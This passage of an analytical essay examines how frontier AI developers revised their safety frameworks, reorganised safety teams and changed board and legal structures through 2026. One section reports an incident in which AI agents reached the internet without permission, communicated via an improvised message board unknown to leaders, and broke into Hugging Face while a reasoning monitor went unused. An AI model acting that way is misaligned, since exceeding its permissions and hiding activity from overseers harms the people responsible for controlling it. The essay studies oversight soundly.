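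But they identify an important change. The old policy started from a high level of protection, which Anthropic could lower if its competitors fell short. The new one starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Usually nobody knows how good the competitors' safeguards are. In that situation the old policy required Anthropic to keep the high level until it had a reason to lower it, whereas the new one lets it stay at the lower level until it has a reason to improve.

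Williams and Freund also think that a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world. Anthropic would not achieve the same effect by calling a danger unacceptably high in a Risk Report and then defending the release. They suggest some less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain level of capability. These would have reached the core of the organisation without a pause of several years. It is hard to explain by competition alone why Anthropic didn't make them, since requiring a board vote would hardly have made it fall behind the frontier.

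### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and published a marked-up copy each time. It described version 3.1 as mostly a clarification. Zhu traced all 61 of its commitments and found five material changes, four that weakened the policy and one that added to it. The marked-up copy showed all five, but anyone who read only the two written summaries would have missed two.

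One of the clarifications was that Anthropic remains free to pause in cases the policy does not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. This offers only a little reassurance, because a company can consider pausing without a policy that says so.

The most consequential revisions concern the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", which triggers both the compulsory outside review and the remaining promises to delay. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model could cross it either by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by helping to double the rate of progress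 that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Version 3.4 makes the second condition harder to meet by requiring that progress also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much.

For example, suppose AI capabilities once improved by at most 10 points a year on some index. A shortage of chips would now cut this to 5, but research done by AI systems keeps it at 10. This meets the condition on speed in version 3.1, because progress is double what it would have been without AI, but under version 3.4 progress would have to reach 20 points a year.

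Anthropic says openly that it means to exclude such a case, because the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and steady progress might stay steady. That argument is reasonable, but AI could then be responsible for half the progress in the field without making a model "highly capable" by this route, so neither the outside review nor the promises to delay would apply.

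Some of Anthropic's later changes tightened its framework in one respect and loosened it in another. Before version 3.3, a model met the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if it gave significant help towards weapons with effects "far beyond" those of COVID-19. Now effects comparable to COVID-19 are enough, but the model has to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose each redaction in its public Risk Reports. It also stopped promising the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance and guaranteed it to at least 200 employees instead, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. In version 3.2, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust some powers over outside review.

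### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Google DeepMind changed its definition of the first threshold for AI research in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to do this, with progress accelerating from "historical rates". The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions of such thresholds.

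Zhu treats the lost number as a weakening. One could object that "e.g. 2x" was only an example, and Zhu's own rules generally ignore changes to examples. The missing dates are harder to defend, because "historical rates" could refer to almost any period. The missing "can" may matter more than either. A test before the model went into use could have shown that it met the old threshold, but it meets the new one only once it has already sped up AI development. The response that the clause was meant to trigger may therefore come after this core activity has changed.

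The same version allowed Google DeepMind, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how much risk the model would add to the risk from competitors' models. It also replaced a promise that safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe) "will be updated" through red-teaming with a statement that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Version 3.1, in April 2026, was the exception among Google DeepMind's revisions. It strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. The company's account of these changes was the most lopsided for any revision in the study. On the strict reading, it clearly announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

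xAI had one of the few thresholds that outsiders could easily check. It would accept a model for release only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026 it replaced this with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and gave no account of the change. Half is a generous allowance for lying, so the old threshold may not have been a great loss, but at least a model could fail it.

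Meta's April 2026 revision changed the core of its framework less than the new wording suggests. For models at its "high" level of risk, the instruction changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which Meta stated plainly in its changelog. But Meta had already told its staff to reduce such risks to a moderate level, and the new text still forbids a release without strong evidence that mitigations have done so. Meta had been less open in March 2025, when it replaced its first framework with an altered file under the same version number. One alteration narrowed the framework to models that exceed the current frontier, excluding those that only match it.

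### OpenAI and its rivals' conduct

OpenAI weakened a larger share of its commitments than any other developer that made a sizeable revision. It loosened 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it materially changed between the first version and version 2. Yet when it introduced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for reducing them.

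Revisions have loosened the written frameworks in some ways and tightened them in others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists its five conditions for counting a capability as a risk: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. This makes the framework easier to apply, but the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that it now covers only dangers somebody has already named and can measure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a short online review, welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it includes so little on how reliable safeguards must be.

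The clause on rivals had the most direct effect on the core of the organisation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI previously would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". OpenAI announced that, under version 2, it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. Whether OpenAI may release a model now depends partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

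Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI now all have clauses that let competitors' conduct affect what they must do. Each can argue that a developer gains little by holding back alone, but together the clauses could lower standards. Suppose that Tarnfield's filter blocks 99% of dangerous questions, and a rival releases an equally capable model with a filter that blocks 80%. If Tarnfield then lowers its own to 90%, a third company that also used to insist on 99% can point to two competitors with weaker filters. OpenAI's clause has no provision for raising standards when a rival does better. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if this costs no more than it cost the competitor, but it will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

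OpenAI also made two changes that do not appear among the twelve items in its changelog. It dropped its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models, keeping only a discretionary clause on third-party testing. It also added a footnote under which smaller or adjusted copies of a model below the "High" level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how it complies with the law, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

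### Revising a rule as it starts to bind

Developers have often loosened a rule at about the time it began to cause trouble. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. It had also failed to design some tests to show a required safety margin, and it dropped that requirement. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the old threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

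These changes could reflect either retreat or learning, since people usually discover what is wrong with a rule when they first try to apply it. Anthropic's reason for the longer deadline was that teams were running frequent tests at the expense of good ones. Its reason for leaving out insiders was that large numbers of people are more likely to get dangerous biological help by jailbreaking a model than by stealing it. Both reasons are sensible. Barkett and colleagues proposed timing as a clue, but it cannot distinguish retreat from learning here, because a test result that nearly crosses a threshold both provides new evidence about the danger and brings the burden of dealing with it closer.

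A more useful check is whether the new rule still requires the developer to do something about the problem that exposed the old rule's weakness. The change to the six-month deadline passes this check, since Anthropic still had to run the tests. The insider exclusion fails it, because afterwards the ASL-3 standard required no protection against an employee capable of stealing the weights. The change to the research threshold is a mixed case. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and version 3.0 made risk reporting a regular duty. But Anthropic now has to describe the risks and explain why it is going ahead, whereas the old policy required it to show that it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

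OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework in similar circumstances. Much of the document dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or had crossed the thresholds in it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI described the rewrite as part of a broader tightening and not solely a response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, was close to the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which version 2 of the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

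The practices announced with the rewrite do reach the core of the organisation, because they affect how OpenAI builds models and use a substantial amount of computing power, the company's scarcest input. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of advanced models that can use outside tools, with a system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

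By September, Zhu's collection contained no third version of the framework. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its approach by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after release. Even if such practices are strict, OpenAI can remain free to relax them. The rewritten framework's clause on "Critical" models will therefore be important. The summer's incidents will have led to a rule about whether the company may train if that clause requires OpenAI to stop a training run when containment or monitoring fails. If OpenAI only has to describe the safeguards in use, it will have replaced a condition on development with a duty to report.

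## Whether reorganising safety teams moved authority

A rule that halts a training run works only if somebody in the company can enforce it, and frameworks seldom make clear who that is. Changes to safety teams can mislead outsiders, who tend to rely on them instead and take a new team as progress and a dissolved one as retreat. A company can break up a team and give its members more say over the next model, or keep a team's name after cutting its budget.

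A reorganisation reaches the core of a developer if it changes at least one of these:

- who can delay a training run or a release
- to whom that person answers
- what staff and computing power that person commands
- the terms on which employees may object

Suppose Tarnfield moves its twelve biology testers from the safety department to the training department. If they keep their own budget and still report their results to the chief executive, little has changed except their department. But if the head of training sets their pay and reads their results first, authority has moved, even though their jobs are the same.

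OpenAI is the obvious test case because it has often reorganised its safety staff and journalists have followed it closely. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group gives advice on a release, and the chief executive or a chosen delegate makes the final decision. The safety teams therefore had no published veto, but they could still lose chips, staff and leaders whom executives listened to.

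### The promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers into its wider research arm. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

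Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the 20% promise. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, even though the team's total computing budget never came close to 20%. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Leike said under his own name.

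OpenAI's promise was ambiguous because the company meant to spread the computing power over four years. Suppose it had secured the equivalent of 100,000 chips. On a generous reading, the team would have had 20,000 of them for all four years. On a narrower reading, its total use over those years would have equalled 20,000 chips running for one year, an average of 5,000 at a time. Even on the generous reading, the team's share would have fallen to 5% of the company's capacity once OpenAI owned 400,000 chips.

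On the least generous reading of the promise, the team could be far below 20% after ten months and still be on schedule. The refused requests are therefore better evidence than the total, since a team with a guaranteed budget shouldn't have to keep asking for it. When OpenAI dissolved the team, the promise still had three years to run but no longer had a recipient. OpenAI had created a new research programme, but the company's leaders still decided who got chips one request at a time.

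OpenAI presented the move as a way to integrate these researchers with the rest of the company. Holmes, in The Information, thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, partly because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Sam Altman. Altman also took charge of a new safety committee later that month (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He has since told staff that he has given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, according to a report in The Information relayed by Ben's Bites in *Sam Altman told staff he has ceded oversight of OpenAI's safety*. The handover closed no team, but it was a change to the core of the organisation because it changed who safety staff answer to.

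### Two teams that gave advice

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people. He resigned in October 2024, saying that no frontier developer was ready and that he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its members across the company. OpenAI lost a senior person whose job was to tell executives things they might not want to hear, but these changes did not affect who could stop a model.

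The Mission Alignment team probably had even less power. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. OpenAI disbanded the team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer first reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*).

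Panda writes that the team was meant to keep OpenAI's models safe and aligned with human values, while Platformer writes that it promoted the company's mission. If Platformer is right, the closure had little direct effect on how OpenAI built or released models. The team's small size also suggests this. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees that March, according to Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy in *OpenAI*, so the team made up about one employee in 640.

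Some changes instead gave somebody a clearer job close to release decisions. In early 2025 OpenAI put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that advises on releases, which Sandhini Agarwal then chaired. In February 2026 it recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to head its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Neither arrangement lasted long in that form. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and Scandinaro had lost his post by August.

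### The merger of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head and now reports to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which draws on a report in Wired.

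Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo explaining the merger that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" because it was training models much faster and releasing them more often. He said in a separate statement that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions on models, products and launches.

The merger passes the second part of the test, because the head of safety now has a boss who is also responsible for research. According to aidatumpoint's critical commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Glaese herself reports to Chen. It is harder to say how much independence the safety organisation lost. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation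 under a research leader. If so, the July merger may have formalised an arrangement that already existed in part.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. According to the report, OpenAI gave these duties to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks, and described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relays the report and quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". It also quotes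 an anonymous source on "a bubbling sense of anxiety" at the company.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement to several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, and that all of them reported to Jain. Engadget corrected its earlier story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It understood that Scandinaro no longer headed the team and that nothing else about it had changed.

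Both sides accept that the work continues. They also agree that different senior people lead it in different areas, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which adds that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The two sides disagree about whether the people doing the work still form a team, or now belong to other teams and share only a reporting line to Jain.

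The lack of a head of Preparedness may matter more for authority than the disputed word. Suppose a model scores just below the thresholds for both biology and cyberattacks. Each subject leader can truthfully report that it passed, but somebody has to notice that it nearly failed twice and ask whether the two abilities are more dangerous together. A head of Preparedness would naturally do this. Jain could do it too, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety systems. OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether she or anyone else has taken over this job.

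| Event at OpenAI | What moved | What did not | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment dissolved, May 2024 | Researchers, into the wider research arm | Leaders' control over chips | How much computing power the team received |
| AGI Readiness dissolved, October 2024 | Staff, to other teams | Power over releases | Who took over its role as a critic |
| Mission Alignment dissolved, early 2026 | Seven employees; Achiam, to a new title | Power over releases | Whether the seven still work on the mission |
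| Safety and research merged, July 2026 | The head of safety's reporting line | The published rule on who decides releases | Whether safety staff can appeal past research leaders |
| Preparedness changed, July–August 2026 | Scandinaro, out of the top post | The work itself | Whether a single team remains, and who combines its findings |

### Closer to the models, or further from a veto

OpenAI's case for merging safety with research addresses a real problem. Ali and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both found that ethics staff and red-teamers became involved late. People who work beside the engineers can object while changes are still easy to make, and they are more likely to know what the engineers are building.

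The attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a team noticed in late May that an agent (a model working through a task by itself) had posted on an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on the evaluations involved. The company later found that the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

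Fixing either failure required people with access to the research systems and a way for warnings to travel quickly between teams. A separate safety department would not have fixed either one, however good its reports. The warning went astray weeks before news of the merger, so the merger can't have been the cause, and Chen's complaint about coordination looks fair.

The objection to the merger is that it leaves nobody with a reason to say no to a launch. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch, but OpenAI has put them inside it. If Tarnfield's filter blocks 985 dangerous questions when the framework requires 990, an independent tester can fail it. But a tester whose boss has promised the model for 1 March will be tempted to pass it, perhaps without being asked.

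Each argument is strongest for a different kind of work. Engineers who build a filter should work closely with those who train the model, because they need its details early. The people who decide whether the filter is good enough need more distance from the training team. Tarnfield could therefore move its filter engineers into the training department and have its testers report to someone else. Chen's memo and OpenAI's statement about Preparedness do not distinguish between the two jobs, so the main worry is that OpenAI moved both.

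A record of safety objections before and after the merger would help show whether authority moved, but it could be hard to interpret. Suppose safety staff objected to ten releases in the year before the merger and delayed six, then objected to four in the year after and delayed all four. Their success rate would have risen from 60% to 100%, while the number of delays fell. Engineers might have started fixing problems before anyone had to object, or safety staff might have stopped raising objections they expected to lose.

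Flaws found after release could show which of these explanations is right. If outsiders found eight serious flaws in the earlier year's models and two in the later year's, with a similar number of releases and equally thorough testing, the merger probably helped. If they found fifteen in the later year's models, the silence inside the company would be much more worrying. It would also help to know how often research leaders overruled safety staff, and whether anyone could take such disagreements to the chief executive or the board.

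OpenAI has since published one change that directly affects authority. After the Hugging Face attack, it said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects the researchers and security engineers on call to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives fairly junior people some power over a core activity and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It gives them no say over launch dates, and their power to pause is much weaker if a research leader can lift the pause an hour later.

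Altman told TIME that OpenAI had also redirected a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View. Fortune (2026) reports that the new safeguards add 20% computing overhead to parts of training, coincidentally the same percentage as in the Superalignment promise. The 2023 promise gave a team chips for its own research, but leaders could refuse its requests one at a time. The new overhead is part of training itself, so teams training models must accept it for as long as the rule stands. This builds the safeguard more deeply into the company's technology but gives safety researchers less freedom to study dangers nobody has yet thought to monitor.

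In September Jain said that a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). A head of safety placed under research can evidently still speak publicly for the company about a delay, but we can't tell from her statement whether she made the decision or announced someone else's.

### What other developers did with their safety staff

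OpenAI's rivals have also moved safety staff closer to the people who build models, sometimes while hiring more of them. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the company's responsible-AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, saying he wanted them nearer to where the models are built. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. But headcount alone is weak evidence of whether the team could delay a release of Gemini, the company's main model.

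Meta gave much the same reason in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products. A later change at Meta affected authority far more directly. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of the risk reviews for its apps. Product teams had needed reviewers' approval before releasing a feature, but under the plan they would usually fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision. Meta said it would keep human reviewers for new and complex issues. The plan is an example of a company taking a veto away from reviewers, but the reviews mostly concerned privacy and harm to users, so it is not evidence about Meta's frontier models.

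Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was rushing OpenAI's models into its products. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and reported a year later that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, up from 350. Both facts are compatible with Ahlawat and colleagues' finding that ethics staff had more control over measuring problems than fixing them.

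xAI had less to reorganise. CNN reported in January 2026 that several people had left its already small safety team in the weeks before users began producing sexualised images of real people with its chatbot, Grok. A few resignations from a small team can remove most of what a company knows about a risk, and an organisation chart would not show that vulnerability.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer approve alternative safeguards jointly with the chief executive, a much clearer grant of authority than anything OpenAI has published about its safety teams. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist. Critics who object to OpenAI's safety head answering to a research leader should be at least as uneasy about a research leader holding the safety post himself. Anthropic's defenders would probably reply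 that Kaplan has enough standing to make other departments cooperate, as they did over the jailbreak filter. Both points seem right, so Kaplan's research role seems to limit his independence as safety officer while adding to his influence.

### The terms on which employees may object

Hannan and Freeman count the terms of membership, like authority, as part of an organisation's core, and OpenAI made its clearest change to those terms. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and said the shares he could lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

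Within a week of the first story, OpenAI said it would not take back earned shares and released most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. This reduced what people stood to lose by speaking out, for engineers and sales staff as much as for safety researchers. The change came from press coverage and staff anger, not from a safety framework. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Since version 2.0, its framework has included a promise not to use such clauses to discourage public warnings about safety.

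Freedom to speak after leaving is a weaker protection than freedom to object while employed. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked developers for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and for a promise not to retaliate against those who went public when other routes failed. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October. Employees can cite a written policy, but its value depends on what happens to the first person who uses it to oppose a launch that executives want. California's law now also protects some safety staff, and a company cannot remove that protection by rewriting its policy.

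Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left, leaving roughly 16 of 30, and that those who remained were increasingly marginalised. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The count is Kokotajlo's own estimate and depends on whose work he classed as AGI safety. An earlier Fortune article (2024) reported that newer recruits often came from product, sales and marketing, while many early employees had come from AI research or safety. Departures and hiring of this kind can change the make-up of a company's staff without any dismissals or changes in policy.

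It is easy to read too much into departures, though. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, but Axios reported that its chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy left in about the same period. The safety departures may therefore partly reflect wider turnover among OpenAI's leaders. Some researchers also continue their work at a rival, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. His move weakened OpenAI's safety research but strengthened Anthropic's. Anthropic has also lost staff, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

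A departure is more informative when the person explains it and saw releases up close. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches over three and a half years, then left and published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He blames the culture and does not think another rule would fix it. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

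Under the old exit agreement, Robinson could have lost his shares for publishing his essay, so the 2024 change gave former employees a freedom they have used. But he had been responsible for the reports that accompanied 12 launches, and he still concluded that he could not get the company to take enough care while he worked there.

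## Whether missions, legal structures and boards hold developers to safety

Safety staff such as Robinson can only try to persuade the people above them, but a board of directors can dismiss a chief executive. Directors also have a legal purpose to serve, which in a few AI companies includes the good of humanity. Hannan and Freeman thought the mission was the hardest core feature to change. But OpenAI has reworded its mission several times with little apparent trouble, so the difficulty can't lie in the wording. The better test of whether a mission binds a developer is what the law requires of its directors and who can enforce it.

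### Did OpenAI drop "safely" from its mission?

OpenAI has stated its mission in several documents with different legal force. The 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, is a public promise. The certificate of incorporation sets the purpose that directors have a duty to serve. As a charity, OpenAI also had to summarise its mission each year on a tax form, which the tax authority can use to judge whether the charity should keep its exemption (Willison, 2026).

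In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 form, it cut this to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the new version omitted the word "safely".

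Fortune (2026) also wrongly reported that every earlier filing included "safely". Willison compared the forms from 2016 onwards and found that OpenAI added the word to the sentence only in 2022, though earlier forms mentioned safe AI technology in other ways.

| Text | On safety | On money |
|---|---|---|
| Tax form for 2016 | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
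| Charter, 2018 | Not in the mission sentence, but a later passage promises to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity |
| Tax forms for 2022 and 2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Unconstrained", as before |
| Tax form for 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Legal purpose, as Delaware summarised it in 2025 | Includes "safe development and distribution" of AGI | Nothing |

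The 2024 sentence is nearly the same as the one that opens the Charter, so OpenAI was returning to older wording. The missing words about financial return may be more revealing, because OpenAI was by then preparing to offer investors a normal stake in its profits. Neither deletion changed the directors' duties, which the certificate of incorporation governed. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, left the purpose in that certificate unchanged. OpenAI's legal duties did change in October 2025, but through its corporate structure, which the tax form hardly describes.

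### A charity that owned a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders to hold its directors to account, so the state's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

In 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors were likely to give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their stake for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit parent. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had to accept that the subsidiary's duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. On paper, the directors could have withdrawn OpenAI's best-selling product for the good of humanity, and investors could not have voted them out.

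### The five days in November 2023

The board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. It said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this hindered their work. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had withheld information and given the board inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If this is accurate, the board had a good reason to act, because directors can't oversee safety, whatever their powers, if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

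The board's critics objected mainly to how it acted. It gave staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, almost no explanation, and it had no convincing plan for what would follow. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who joined him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them also held valuable equity, and the dismissal endangered OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

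Altman returned after five days. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and then signed the staff letter against it, also lost his seat. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and reported in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. It also criticised the directors for acting hastily and without hearing Altman's side. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

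The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. OpenAI's board had formal authority throughout, and no court questioned the dismissal. Real authority belonged to the people who could leave and the company that supplied the computing power, because the directors would have controlled very little without researchers and chips.

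A board may still be able to overrule an AI company's management on safety. The directors removed a popular leader and would not explain why, which is about the hardest thing a board could ask staff to accept. A board that delayed one model for six weeks and published the test result that worried it would be asking for much less, and some employees might support it.

### The bargain of October 2025

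OpenAI then proposed to take its business out of the nonprofit's control altogether. The attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and OpenAI instead turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The cap on returns disappeared. In exchange for not opposing the deal, the two states obtained conditions, which appear in California's memorandum and in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

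- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get.
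- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or to give up control.

On paper, a committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can overrule Altman on a release. This change in authority is much firmer than anything OpenAI did with its safety teams. Managers can't undo it by editing a policy, because the memorandum ends only if both OpenAI and the state agree in writing.

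The mission's legal priority has become narrower, though. Under the 2019 structure, the mission came before profit in every decision. Now directors must ignore financial considerations only on "safety and security issues", a term neither state's document defines. If Tarnfield had this rule, its directors could not consider lost sales when deciding whether to release a model whose filter blocks 985 dangerous questions instead of 990. But if they were deciding whether to train a model ten times larger because a rival was doing so, they could call that a question of strategy and consider investors' money, even though the decision might matter far more for safety.

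Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The dismissal of Altman is arguably an exception, but it ended with most of the directors responsible losing their seats, so on balance it supports Weissman's view.

The overlap between the two boards is another weakness. Delaware required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. OpenAI's 2024 tax form lists nine nonprofit directors. With a board that size, seven people could sit on both boards and would partly be supervising themselves. California's remedy is annual training on the separate duties of the two roles, given partly by the company's own compliance chief.

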